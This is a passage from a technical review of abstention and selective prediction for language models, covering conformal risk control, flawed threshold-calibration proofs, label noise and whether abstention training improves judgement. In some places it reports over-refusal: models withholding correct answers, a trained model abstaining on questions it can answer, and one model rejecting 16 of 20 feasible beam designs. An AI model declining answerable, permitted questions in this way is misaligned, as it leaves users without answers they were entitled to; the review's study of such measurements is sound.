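This running sum is taken down the ranking, starting from the most confident answer. Each right answer lowers it by α and each wrong one raises it by 1 − α. One natural rule is to release answers down to the last rank where the sum is at or below −1. The margin of 1 allows for the new question, which can add at most 1 − α.

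Suppose that α = 0.1 and that the first ten answers are right, the eleventh is wrong and the next nine are right.

| Answers released | Wrong | Running sum | At or below −1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −1.0 | yes |
| 11 | 1 | −0.1 | no |
| 19 | 1 | −0.9 | no |
| 20 | 1 | −1.0 | yes |

The sum passes after the first ten answers, fails after one error, and passes again only after nine more right answers, so the chosen cut jumps from rank 10 to rank 20. If the twentieth answer had been wrong, the sum there would have been 0 and the cut would have been at rank 10. A single label therefore determines whether the system answers the questions between those ranks.

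This breaks the proof behind conformal risk control. That proof assumes that counting the unknown question as an error can only raise the threshold, and that a higher threshold can only remove errors. Here, one more question can move the threshold a long way in either direction, and moving it can raise or lower selective risk. The scan also favors thresholds where the calibration set happened to contain few errors, so the calibration error rate can understate the risk on a new question.

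Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure uses a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that such a search may not end on a threshold that meets the target, because the thresholds that meet it may not form a single continuous range.

### A counterexample

The rule with a required sum of −1 comes from linear expectation constraints, a method published earlier in 2026 with a proof that it controls selective risk on average. In November, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), a team with the same lead author, showed that the proof was wrong. Their paper, *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructs a case in which the rule exceeds its target.

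In their example, the most confident 10% of answers are all correct, the next 10% are all wrong, the next 40% are correct and the last 40% are wrong. With a target error rate of 20%, an operator who knew this could safely release up to 12.5% of answers, or between 50% and 62.5%, but no share between 12.5% and 50%.

The operator in the example has only 25 labelled questions. Wang and colleagues added up the results over all 3,276 ways that 25 questions can divide among the four bands. On average, the rule answers 26.0% of questions, and 20.8% of its answers are wrong. The excess is small, but the calculation is exact, so the theorem is false as stated.

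On real questions, the rule's error rate was usually close to its target. It exceeded the target in 21 of the 60 combinations of model, question set and target, mostly by a small amount. In four of those 21, all on TriviaQA, the excess was larger than random variation between the splits would easily explain.

The same algebra shows why a nearly valid proof may not be enough. If the average of the running sum, per question, can exceed zero by as much as β, then

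selective risk ≤ α + β/coverage.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the limit is 12% at 50% coverage but 30% at 5% coverage. A small gap in the proof therefore matters most for systems that abstain often.

### Starting from a safe threshold

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to begin with a threshold that is strict enough to leave room for error, which they call a safe anchor. Its margin is

η = coverage at the anchor × (α − selective risk at the anchor).

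With a 20% error target, an anchor that releases 60% of answers with 5% of them wrong has a margin of 0.09. A nearly perfect anchor that releases only 2% of answers has a margin of less than 0.004. The operator certifies the margin on one set of labelled questions, then uses a second set to extend the cut past the anchor by at most h answers.

The new question falls within this extension with probability at most h/(n + 1), and it adds at most 1 − α to the sum if its answer is wrong. The extension therefore can't use up the margin as long as

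(1 − α)h ≤ (n + 1)η.

The full condition also allows for the small chance that the anchor fails on the second set. In one run with 2,738 calibration questions and a certified margin of 0.0806, the cut could move by up to 275 answers. This is the direct version of the method. The stability version, which gives the paper its name, is more cautious. It bounds how far the cut could move if any one question were missing and requires a reserve large enough to cover the effect.

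The team tested four Qwen models on three question sets, with 100 random splits of each. The table shows coverage for Qwen2.5-32B at a 20% target, with selective risk in brackets.

| Question set | Earlier rule | Anchor alone | Stability version | Direct version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 100.0% (16.0%) | 67.3% (5.4%) | 74.5% (7.0%) | 77.5% (7.8%) |
| ARC-Challenge | 99.9% (4.7%) | 93.3% (2.6%) | 99.8% (4.7%) | 99.9% (4.7%) |
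| TriviaQA | 63.8% (20.2%) | 37.2% (9.9%) | 0% | 39.0% (10.4%) |

On CommonsenseQA, the model was wrong on only 16% of all questions, so it could have met the 20% target without abstaining. The direct version still withheld more than a fifth of its answers. Much of this abstention came from choosing the anchor with the largest margin. When the team instead chose the certified anchor with the highest coverage, the system answered almost every question.

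On CommonsenseQA, 23% of the answers that the direct version added to the anchor were wrong. This error rate is above the target but within the guarantee, because the anchor's answers were much more accurate than required.

A small margin can leave few or no questions answered, as happened on TriviaQA. The typical certified margin for Qwen2.5-32B was 0.0165, which allowed the cut to move by only 45 answers, compared with 279 on CommonsenseQA. The stability version could certify nothing and abstained on every question. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the anchor passed certification in two of the 100 splits, and average coverage was 0.4%. The earlier rule, which had no valid guarantee, answered 34.7% of the same model's questions, with 19.9% wrong.

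Qwen2.5-32B answered 61% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and 84% of the CommonsenseQA questions, which probably left it with fewer nearly error-free answers on TriviaQA to build a margin from. Poor discrimination doesn't explain the difference between the two question sets, since the score discriminated about equally well on both, with an AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.85 on CommonsenseQA.

An older method, Learn then Test, often does better. It fixes a short list of thresholds in advance and tests each one separately. Each test computes the probability of seeing the observed number of errors, or fewer, if selective risk were exactly α. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds corrects for the repeated testing, so the method remains valid even though risk rises and falls along the list. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, with 20 thresholds, it had higher coverage than the direct version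 in 51 of 60 combinations and lower coverage in six. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B and the same 6,572 labels, it answered 99.9% of questions.

Learn then Test's guarantee also applies to the particular threshold that the operator installs, whereas the new method's guarantee holds on average over the thresholds that different final calibration sets would produce. An operator who plans to install one threshold and keep it has little reason to prefer the new method. Wang and colleagues accept that their experiments don't show a practical advantage over Learn then Test.

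### Confidence intervals

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, also aim for a selective-risk guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv, they calculate an upper confidence limit on selective risk at each candidate threshold, then choose the highest-coverage threshold whose limit is at most α.

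Their theorem requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided by the length of the list. Their algorithm instead tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and leaves δ undivided. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a fixed order and needs no division because it stops at the first failure. But the algorithm continues after a failure, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

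The results were mostly good. At a 5% target on TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 71.6% of the questions and got 4.2% of those wrong. On CommonsenseQA, however, the method found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 random splits, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%.

Even a correct proof of this kind would allow that, because finding no threshold counts as a success. The proof limits how often a bad threshold is certified, but not the error rate when a weak model passes by luck. Wang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the target error rate is 20%, the model is wrong on 40% of questions, and its scores are unrelated to its errors. With 20 certification questions, the model passes only if it gets all of them right, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts. The system therefore almost never answers, but when it does, 40% of its answers are wrong.

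### Guarantees for groups

A limit on the average error rate can be met even when one group of questions has a much higher error rate. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) therefore set a separate threshold for each group, plus one for all questions together. They divide δ by the number of thresholds they certify so that all the limits can hold at once.

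This makes certification harder. With δ = 0.05, certifying a 10% limit takes at least 29 released answers with no errors. Dividing δ by five raises that minimum to 44 in each group.

On ARC-Challenge with a 10% risk target, coverage for Qwen3-4B fell from 84.9% with a single threshold to 47.8% with group thresholds. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 69.5% to 47.5%. Selective risk dropped from about 7% to about 2% for both models, far below the target, so much of the lost coverage went toward reducing risk further than the operator had asked for.

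It is less clear whom the guarantee protects. ARC-Challenge came without subject labels, so its questions were grouped as easy, medium or hard by the model's own confidence. A question that misses its group's threshold can still be answered if it meets the overall threshold, where the limit again applies only to the average over all the questions that fall back on it.

The proof also has a gap. It divides δ among the groups but not among the 100 candidate thresholds that the method tries in each one, and it relies on selective risk being monotone, which it isn't. The single-threshold method in the same paper also searches without a correction, and its error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, even though δ was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but a valid confidence limit holds at any sample size. The uncorrected search is a more likely cause, along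 with random variation in the test sets.

### Choosing coverage instead of risk

Xu and colleagues let the operator choose the coverage, and they then calculate a lower limit on the share of answers that are right. The threshold is a percentile of the calibration scores, so setting it takes no labels. Average coverage on new questions is within 1/(n + 1) of the chosen level, where n is the number of calibration scores.

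The limit on correctness is weaker than it looks. Suppose that a model gets 600 of 1,000 calibration questions right, and that the threshold for 50% coverage releases 450 of those right answers. The formula gives approximately

(450/600) × (600/1,000)/0.5 = 90%,

which is simply the share of released answers that were right on the calibration set. The proof treats the model's accuracy on that set as its true accuracy, so it makes almost no allowance for an unusually easy sample. The result is closer to an estimate than to a guarantee.

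The paper's more useful contribution is its score, which adjusts the model's word probabilities based on how strongly the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the model's internal representations. With Gemma-3-4B, the score had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.86 on six question sets, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the unadjusted probabilities. Building the score required many labels, since the team used 80% of each question set. Across the six sets, an average of 75% of the released answers were right.

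| Method | Operator chooses | What it limits | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | α | Unconditional error rate | Average over all questions and calibration sets |
| Wang and colleagues | α and δ | Selective risk | Average over all answers and final calibration sets |
| Dong and Shinnou | α and δ | Selective risk | All answers under the installed threshold |
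| Salem and colleagues | α, δ and the groups | Selective risk | Answers released under each group's threshold |
| Xu and colleagues | Coverage | Share of answers that are right | Average over all answers, without a full allowance for sampling error |

All five methods assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops this assumption by continually adjusting the threshold using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but its guarantee limits excess errors only over the long run.

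### Wrong labels

A more basic objection is that these methods limit the rate of answers labelled wrong, which may differ from the rate of answers that are actually wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference for text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query.

Evaluators usually run the model's query and a reference query on one database and mark the model's query correct if the results match. This test can accept a query with the wrong meaning. For example, searches for students over 20 and for students aged 20 or over return the same list if no student in the database is 20.

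Liu and colleagues sampled 50 queries for each of 508 questions, grouped those that returned the same result, and used the share in the largest group as the confidence score. They applied conformal risk control with a 10% target. When they relabelled the answers using several databases per question, the unconditional error rate was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher than under the original labels, depending on the model and how they split the data.

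Two SQL experts judged the output of two of the models without knowing how either method had labelled the answers. By their judgement, the unconditional error rates were 20.0% and 17.2%, about twice the target. Selective risk must have been at least as high.

The stricter labels were also unreliable. The experts judged that only about 36% of the answers that failed the stricter test were wrong, and that 15% to 18% of those that passed were wrong too. One cause was the reference queries, which the team estimates were defective for 17.5% of the questions.

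Poor labels can also make a confidence score look better than it is. In this setting, the same databases are used to group the sampled queries and to determine which answers are right. In all 16 combinations tested, scores based on these groups had a higher AUROC when the databases that formed the groups also supplied the labels. Using several databases to form the groups seemed to improve AUROC by about nine points on both models when the same databases supplied the labels. Under the experts' labels, the gain was 7.0 points for one model and 1.5 for the other.

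The choice of labels may matter as much for ordinary questions. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if it was similar enough to the reference answer, and Qwen2.5-7B was wrong 12.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues required an exact match with an accepted answer, ignoring details such as punctuation, and the same model was wrong about 55% of the time. At a 20% target, Dong and Shinnou's method released every answer, while the direct version of Wang and colleagues' method released 0.4%. Different prompts and question selection may explain part of this gap.

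One reply is that training has the same weakness, since refusal-aware tuning and reinforcement learning also depend on labels. The automatic grader in Terven and colleagues' experiment marked many correct answers as wrong. The operator can at least recalculate an externally set threshold when better labels arrive, without retraining the model.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues propose measuring the labelling errors and allowing for them. The true error rate can't be higher than the labelled error rate plus the share of questions where a wrong answer is labelled right. People can estimate that share by checking a small sample by hand. For Temporal Sequences, the team checked 100 answers and adjusted the labelling rule until it made only four mistakes, which supports an allowance of 5 percentage points. An operator who wants a true error rate of at most 10% would then set the target for the labelled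 error rate at 5%.

This works only if the labels are fairly good. For the text-to-SQL model with a true error rate of 20.0%, the allowance would be at least 10 points. That uses up the whole 10% target, so the operator would need better labels before any threshold could be certified.

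## Do errors gather near the threshold more than calibration predicts?

On the first view, most mistaken decisions lie close to the threshold and do little harm, while on the second, the serious errors have scores far above it. Counting where a model's wrong answers fall is, on its own, a misleading way to choose between these views, because even a system with the exact value of p gives many of its wrong answers just above the threshold.

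### The calibrated baseline

Suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score equals p on every question, and the threshold is 0.7. The system then answers 30% of the questions. Among answers with a score of p, a share 1 − p are wrong, so the wrong answers scoring between a and b make up this share of all questions:

((1 − a)² − (1 − b)²)/2.

| Score | Share of all questions | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Share of the answers | Share of the errors |
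|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7–0.8 | 10% | 2.5% | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 10% | 1.5% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 10% | 0.5% | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The one-third of answers nearest the threshold contains more than half of the errors (0.025 of 0.045). Yet every answer this system gives has p above t, so it never makes a mistaken decision under Chow's rule, and all its errors are due to chance.

Over-refusals cluster on the other side of the threshold. The system withholds correct answers to 24.5% of all questions. Scores between 0.6 and 0.7 account for about 14% of its abstentions but 27% of the correct answers it withholds. So clustering near the threshold doesn't show that a model has limited knowledge of its own accuracy.

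A large share of errors at high confidence also doesn't show that errors gather near the threshold less than calibration predicts. Language models often give most of their answers high scores. If 80% of the answers scored about 0.95, 10% about 0.85 and 10% about 0.75, a perfectly calibrated model would make half of its errors in the top group. Only an excess over the share that calibration predicts from the model's actual scores counts as evidence.

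### Three signatures

Three measurements bear on the dispute:

1. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the decision changes when someone asks the same question again, possibly in different words.
2. The near excess is the number of wrong answers with scores just above t, minus the number that calibration predicts.
3. The far excess is the same difference for answers with scores far above t.

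The predicted number of errors in a band of scores is the number of answers in the band multiplied by one minus their average score. Twenty answers averaging 0.85 should include three errors, so seven errors would be four more than predicted. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 1.6, so small bands provide little evidence. The same comparison works below the threshold, where the average score predicts how many withheld answers were right, but it requires access to those answers.

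If the answer stays the same, so does p, so when the decision flips, one of the two decisions must be wrong. A flip rate of 8% therefore means that at least 4% of the decisions were mistaken, averaged over the two rounds. A low flip rate doesn't show that mistakes are rare, because a model that makes the same mistake every time never flips.

A model can also decide badly without any excess errors, because a calibrated score can still give right and wrong answers the same value. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between a real system and an ideal one into irreducible noise, the limits of the model, ranking errors such as this one, and sampling error in the threshold. Excess errors don't isolate any of these parts. For example, a score that is always 0.1 too high produces excess errors even when it ranks answers perfectly.

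### Why totals cannot decide

When Kumaran and colleagues left GPT-4o free to abstain, it answered 30.0% of questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. This gives a selective risk of 30.9%, but very different patterns of error could produce the same totals.

With 1,000 such questions and a threshold of 0.75, the same counts of right and wrong answers can fit either view. If all 434 answers had p = 0.69, every decision to answer was a mistake, but each lost only 0.06 points, for a total of about 26 under Chow's scoring. This fits the view that errors are marginal. If instead 300 answers had p = 1 and 134 had p = 0, only 134 decisions were mistaken, but each lost 0.75 points, for a total of about 100. This fits the view that errors are confident. The number of mistaken decisions also depends on the threshold. If the right threshold were 0.6, no decision to answer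 in the first case would be a mistake.

### Measuring distance with a noisy score

Testing whether mistakes lie near the threshold requires the distance between p and t, but usually only a score is available in place of p. If the system also used that score to decide whether to answer, the test is circular, because the system answered exactly when the score was above t, so none of its decisions looks mistaken.

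Asking each question twice helps, but noise in the score still makes the result less precise. In the noisy-confidence model with σ = 0.1, suppose the system is given each question twice with independent errors, and p is spread evenly. The table shows how often its decision flips under different measures of distance from the threshold.

| Distance | Flips, by true distance | Flips, by distance of the first score |
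|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Measuring distance by the first score makes flips appear to reach further from the threshold than they do. Large errors in the score can have the opposite effect, making serious mistakes look marginal. With a threshold of 0.75, a question with p = 0.3 and a score of 0.8 is 0.45 below the threshold when measured by p, but only 0.05 above it when measured by score.

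Stated confidence creates a further bias towards the first view. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer questions and rate their confidence before any mention of abstaining. The models then saw their own answers and decided whether to release them. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, a verbal rating predicted this decision clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median advantage of 0.13 in AUROC. The median advantage was only 0.02 for rescaled token probabilities. Anyone who measures distance from the threshold by stated confidence will therefore find that decisions follow that confidence closely, even where they follow p much less closely.

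Accuracy over repeated runs is a more independent measure. Kumaran and colleagues ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question, shuffling the options, and recorded how often it was right. They used this accuracy to measure difficulty, but it is also a rough estimate of p. It predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much less well than the model's confidence did (pseudo-R², a standard measure of fit, was 0.019 against 0.106). Part of the gap comes from imprecision in the estimate, since 20 runs leave a standard error of up to 0.11 and the order of the options affects the answer.

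Averaging over several wordings can reduce the noise. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested a range of models on 7,731 facts, each in five wordings. It averaged the confidence in the selected answer, counting a wording as zero if it produced a different answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 11.4 percentage points with one wording to 3.4 with five. If the errors were independent, averaging five scores would cut σ from 0.1 to 0.045. Some of the improvement probably comes from the zeros, which pull down scores that were too high. Averaging also can't remove an error that all five wordings share, such as a false association.

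### Flips when the wording changes

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured flips directly in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They drew 100 TriviaQA questions, dropped one whose answer is disputed (the origin of French fries), and tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the other 99. Each model answered each question once, then estimated the probability that its answer was right. The researchers kept the answer fixed and asked again in two ways, once by paraphrasing the request and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong.

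Holding the answer fixed matters because a new prompt can change the answer and therefore p. When Kumaran and colleagues added the option to abstain, GPT-4o's preferred answer changed on 18% of the questions.

| Model | New wording | Average change in score | Changed by 0.2 or more | Crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
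| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

Between 4% and 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8 flipped, so at least 2% to 4.5% of them were mistaken, averaged over the two wordings. A threshold picked at random between 0 and 1 falls between two scores with a probability equal to the gap between them, so the average flip rate over all thresholds equals the average change in score. The last column is close to that average in every row, so the flip rate is not specific to 0.8.

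Rewording changed most scores very little and a few by a lot. Of the 99 scores, 4 moved by 0.2 or more, whereas normally distributed noise with the same average change of 0.043 would move only about one in 5,000 that far. This contradicts the noisy-confidence model's assumption that large errors are very rare. It also means that a flip doesn't show that p was close to the threshold.

Answers can also flip without rewording. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) tested small models on 12,148 questions that invite a stereotyped answer but give no basis for choosing anyone, so "unknown" is always correct. Between runs that differed only in their random seed, from under 1% to 27% of a model's refusals turned into stereotyped answers. Rath therefore subtracts the flip rate from repetition alone before attributing any change to training. Meyer and colleagues did not make this correction.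 The omission matters little for DeepSeek, which they ran without random sampling for these judgements, but some of Sonnet's flips may have come from repetition rather than rewording.

The researchers drew three more answers to each of the same 99 questions. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, including a wrong attribution about a boxer. These six are confident errors if confidence is measured by agreement between answers, but most of them probably are not if it is measured by the confidence the models stated. DeepSeek's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956, so few of its nine errors can have ranked high. Even if the other five had ranked below every right answer, the four repeated errors must on average have ranked below about 90% of the right answers. For Sonnet's two, the corresponding figure is about 75%.

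A flip test would miss stable, confident errors. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested three open models for instability by measuring how far their internal states moved under small disturbances. Overconfident errors were not clearly more sensitive than confident correct answers. A low flip rate is therefore compatible with either view.

### Errors by confidence band

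Calculating the near and far excess requires the number of answers, their accuracy and their average confidence within each band. Few studies publish all three, but *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) does so for six leading models. Each model worked as an agent on 41 questions about a collection of synthetic finance and insurance documents. It answered each question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with those documents buried among others, and gave its confidence from 0 to 100.

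None of the models abstained, so one can apply a threshold afterwards. The table uses a threshold of 80 and combines both conditions. The number in brackets is the number of wrong answers expected from the stated confidence.

| Model | Answers at 80–89 | Wrong (predicted) | Answers at 90–100 | Wrong (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 16 (6.6) | 178 | 14 (10.6) |
| GLM-5.3 | 38 | 11 (5.7) | 183 | 14 (11.0) |
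| Qwen3.8-Max | 37 | 18 (5.7) | 181 | 10 (10.4) |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 23 | 7 (3.0) | 205 | 37 (5.1) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 2 (0.4) | 241 | 43 (3.7) |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2 | 1 (0.3) | 225 | 39 (1.2) |

Fable 5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max made two to three times as many errors as predicted just above the threshold, but roughly the predicted number above 90. The other three models made many more errors than predicted above 90, where nearly all their answers lay.

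An operator who raised the threshold from 80 to 90 for the first three models together would withhold 121 answers, 37% of them wrong, and release 542, 7% of them wrong. For the other three, 18% of the answers at 90 or above were still wrong. Of GPT-5.6-sol's 246 answers, 241 were at 90 or above, so raising the threshold would hardly change which answers were released.

The grading makes these excesses uncertain. Sánchez found that the automatic grader often rejected right answers in an unexpected form, such as a date written another way. With the documents buried, 120 of the 167 wrong answers that came with a number (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more. A provisional automatic regrading reduced that share to about half, so it must have removed roughly 70 or more of the 120. That leaves at most about 50, compared with the 35 that stated confidence predicts. The regrading was too lenient in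 4 of the 34 changes that Sánchez reviewed by hand, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. Sánchez doesn't break the regraded confidence figures down by model, so the division into two groups may not hold after regrading. But GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro stated an average confidence of 98% or more in the top band, so even a few remaining errors per hundred answers would exceed the prediction. The errors also come from only 41 questions, and one badly written question could add up to six errors to a model's total.

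Meyer and colleagues had the same problem. Automatic matching counted 14 DeepSeek errors in 100 questions, but four of those answers were right, including "Hazell" where the reference had "James Hazell". A model usually assigns high confidence to such answers, so marking them wrong especially inflates the excess of errors far from the threshold.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of results. Six models judged whether each of 9,852 texts contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact or a broken instruction, and gave a probability for their verdict. Of GPT-6-sol's wrong verdicts, 69% had a confidence of at least 0.9, but so did 88% of all its verdicts. Wrong verdicts were therefore less common at that confidence than below it, so the 69% figure is not strong support for the second view.

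Models still make more errors far from the threshold than calibration predicts, though the excess is smaller than the 69% suggests. GPT-6-sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 points, so at least 17% of its verdicts were wrong. The 88% of its verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence contained 69% of those errors, which gives them an error rate of about 13% or more, when calibration allows at most 10%. The excess is clearer for GPT-6-luna, which was wrong on 23% of the verdicts it gave with at least 0.9 confidence. Huang and colleagues' smaller post-trained models also made more errors above 0.95 confidence than calibration allows.

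Liu and colleagues also tested whether passing a model's least confident verdicts, those near the threshold, to other models corrects mistakes. They compared the results by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on texts with the error and on texts without it. For false facts, invented facts and conflicts with a source document, this raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single model, and passing on about 20% to 30% of verdicts worked best. The gain was only 0.7 points for broken instructions, and there was none for logical contradictions.

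### Distances known from outside

Experimenters can avoid noisy scores by setting the difficulty themselves. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* with simple pictures, asking, for instance, which of two patches had the higher contrast. The boundary in this task is between two answers, not between answering and abstaining, but the test distinguishes the same two explanations of error. If small disturbances cause errors, an error on an easy picture means that the evidence only just favored the wrong answer, so the model should have little confidence in that answer. A false association could instead produce a confident error on an easy picture.

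The results are consistent with small disturbances causing the errors. As the pictures became easier, Qwen 2.5 7B's confidence rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong in all three visual tasks. Three other models and a memory-based task showed the same pattern. When the models could abstain, they withheld mostly low-confidence answers, and accuracy on the rest was close to 100%. In complex visual reasoning, confidence still helped predict which answers were right, but the full pattern disappeared. The evidence that errors are marginal is therefore strongest in tasks where a single quantity determines the answer.

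Yang and Wang's beam and disk problems are harder, but each design's distance from its limit is known exactly because two independent solvers computed that limit, the load or speed at which the design collapses or bursts.

A model should reject an impossible design when it is sure that no valid answer exists, whereas abstention in selective prediction is for answers that may be wrong. A design's distance from its physical limit also doesn't correspond to its distance from the abstention threshold. For a model that can do the calculation, p is close to 1 just below the limit and drops to 0 just above it, because any number the model gives for the impossible quantity is wrong. A beam 0.03% past collapse is therefore as far below the threshold in p as one 30% past it. The percentage measures how precisely the model has to calculate, not how serious a mistake would be.

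With that caution, the study shows many errors far from the limit. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of the 20 impossible beams in the main set, but solved at least 19 of the 20 possible ones. Across beams and disks, these three models gave full answers to impossible designs 74 times. In 27 of those replies, all from the two Opus models, the model stated the violation or gave a limit below the given load or speed. Errors close to the limit are harder to interpret, because if the printed measurements are rounded, every impossible beam within 3% of collapse in the main set could be possible, and accepting it may be reasonable.

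Decisions also flipped far from the limit. With the ordinary instructions, Opus 5 rejected 1, 3 and 0 of the same 20 impossible beams in three rounds. In the second round, a clearer rule, which told the model to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value, raised its rejections from 3 to 10. On disks, a prompt that gave one point for a right answer and took away nine for a wrong one, equivalent to a threshold of 0.9, raised Opus 4.8's rejections from 5 of 18 to all 18, without any false rejections. Under the same prompt, Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of the 20 possible beams. The new instructions changed when the models declined, not how well they could calculate the limit, so these flips are weak evidence of how close a design was to it.

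## Does abstention training teach a model when to abstain?

Training a model to abstain usually lowers its error rate, but the model may have learned to give better answers, or simply fewer, rather than learned when to abstain. Separating these effects requires comparing the trained model with an external selector applied to the same starting model.

### Comparison at matched coverage

A selector has an adjustable threshold, so it produces a whole risk-coverage curve. A model trained with one fixed reward usually produces a single point, with one coverage and one selective risk. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give an example of why one can't compare two such points directly. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first is wrong on 0.05% of all questions and the second on 8%, but the first is also right on only 4.95%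 of them, against 72% for the second. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

A fair comparison between the trained model and the selector holds coverage fixed. If the trained model answers 70% of the questions, the selector releases the 70% of answers with the highest scores, and whichever of the two has the lower selective risk is better at that coverage.

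Wei and colleagues attributed TruthRL's gains to better recognition of what the model knows, but they did not compare it with a selector that also answered 76% of the questions. Their main evidence is a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of these, compared with 24.0% of the full test set, so its abstentions clearly follow difficulty. But such a selector might have abstained on the same questions.

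### Answering and distinguishing

Selective risk at a given coverage can fall only if the system produces fewer wrong answers, or if it withholds more of the wrong ones and fewer of the right ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues derive a formula that separates these two effects.

Suppose the starting model gets a share r₀ of N questions wrong. After training, or with a selector added, the system answers cN of them. Among those, it may have corrected some of the original errors and spoiled some answers that were right. The number of wrong answers left is

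r₀N − (errors corrected − right answers spoiled) − errors withheld.

Dividing by the cN released answers gives selective risk:

r = r₀/c − g − d(1 − c)/c.

The net gain, g, measures answering ability. It is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of released answers. A selector never changes an answer, so its g is zero. Distinguishing ability, d, is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the starting model got wrong. For random abstention, d equals the starting model's error rate, r₀, on average.

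For example, a model with a starting error rate of r₀ = 0.40 makes 400 errors on 1,000 questions. After training, it answers 700 questions (c = 0.70) and abstains on 300, of which it originally got 240 wrong (d = 0.80). Training also removes a net 35 errors from the 700 answers (g = 0.05). That leaves 125 errors, a selective risk of about 0.18. A selector with the same c and d that didn't change the answers would leave 160 errors, a risk of about 0.23.

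The arithmetic is exact, but d is an imperfect measure of a trained model's judgement because it depends on the starting model's answers. If the trained model abstains on a question that training has made it able to answer, d counts the over-refusal as a sound abstention. d can also fall even though the model's judgement is no worse. When training corrects an answer that a selector would have withheld, the trained model must abstain on another question to keep coverage the same, and the starting model is more likely to have answered that one correctly.

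### Where TruthRL's advantage comes from

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used TruthRL to train three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, separately on three sets of factual questions. For each of the nine combinations, they also applied selectors to the starting model, matching TruthRL's coverage. The selectors used three scores: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens; P(True), the probability of "True" when the model checked its own answer; and semantic entropy over ten extra samples. The table shows averages.

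| Method | Abstentions on questions originally wrong (d) | Net gain in answers (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 59.47% | 0 |
| P(True) | 74.84% | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 84.64% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

TruthRL did much better than token probability at choosing when to abstain, but token probability was hardly better than abstaining at random. The published risks imply that the starting models were wrong on about 55% of the questions, so random abstention would have scored about 55%. Semantic entropy matched TruthRL. It had the higher d in six of the nine combinations, and the two never differed by more than 1.4 points.

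For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA at 72.7% coverage, selective risk was 16.2% with TruthRL and 22.1% with semantic entropy. Better answers lowered TruthRL's risk by 6.1 points relative to semantic entropy, while a slightly worse choice of which questions to abstain on raised it by 0.2.

So TruthRL teaches a model to distinguish its errors about as well as a good selector can without any training, but the selector doesn't improve the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point to a similar finding from 2023 by Feng and colleagues, who traced the benefit of learned rejection in classifiers to a stronger classifier.

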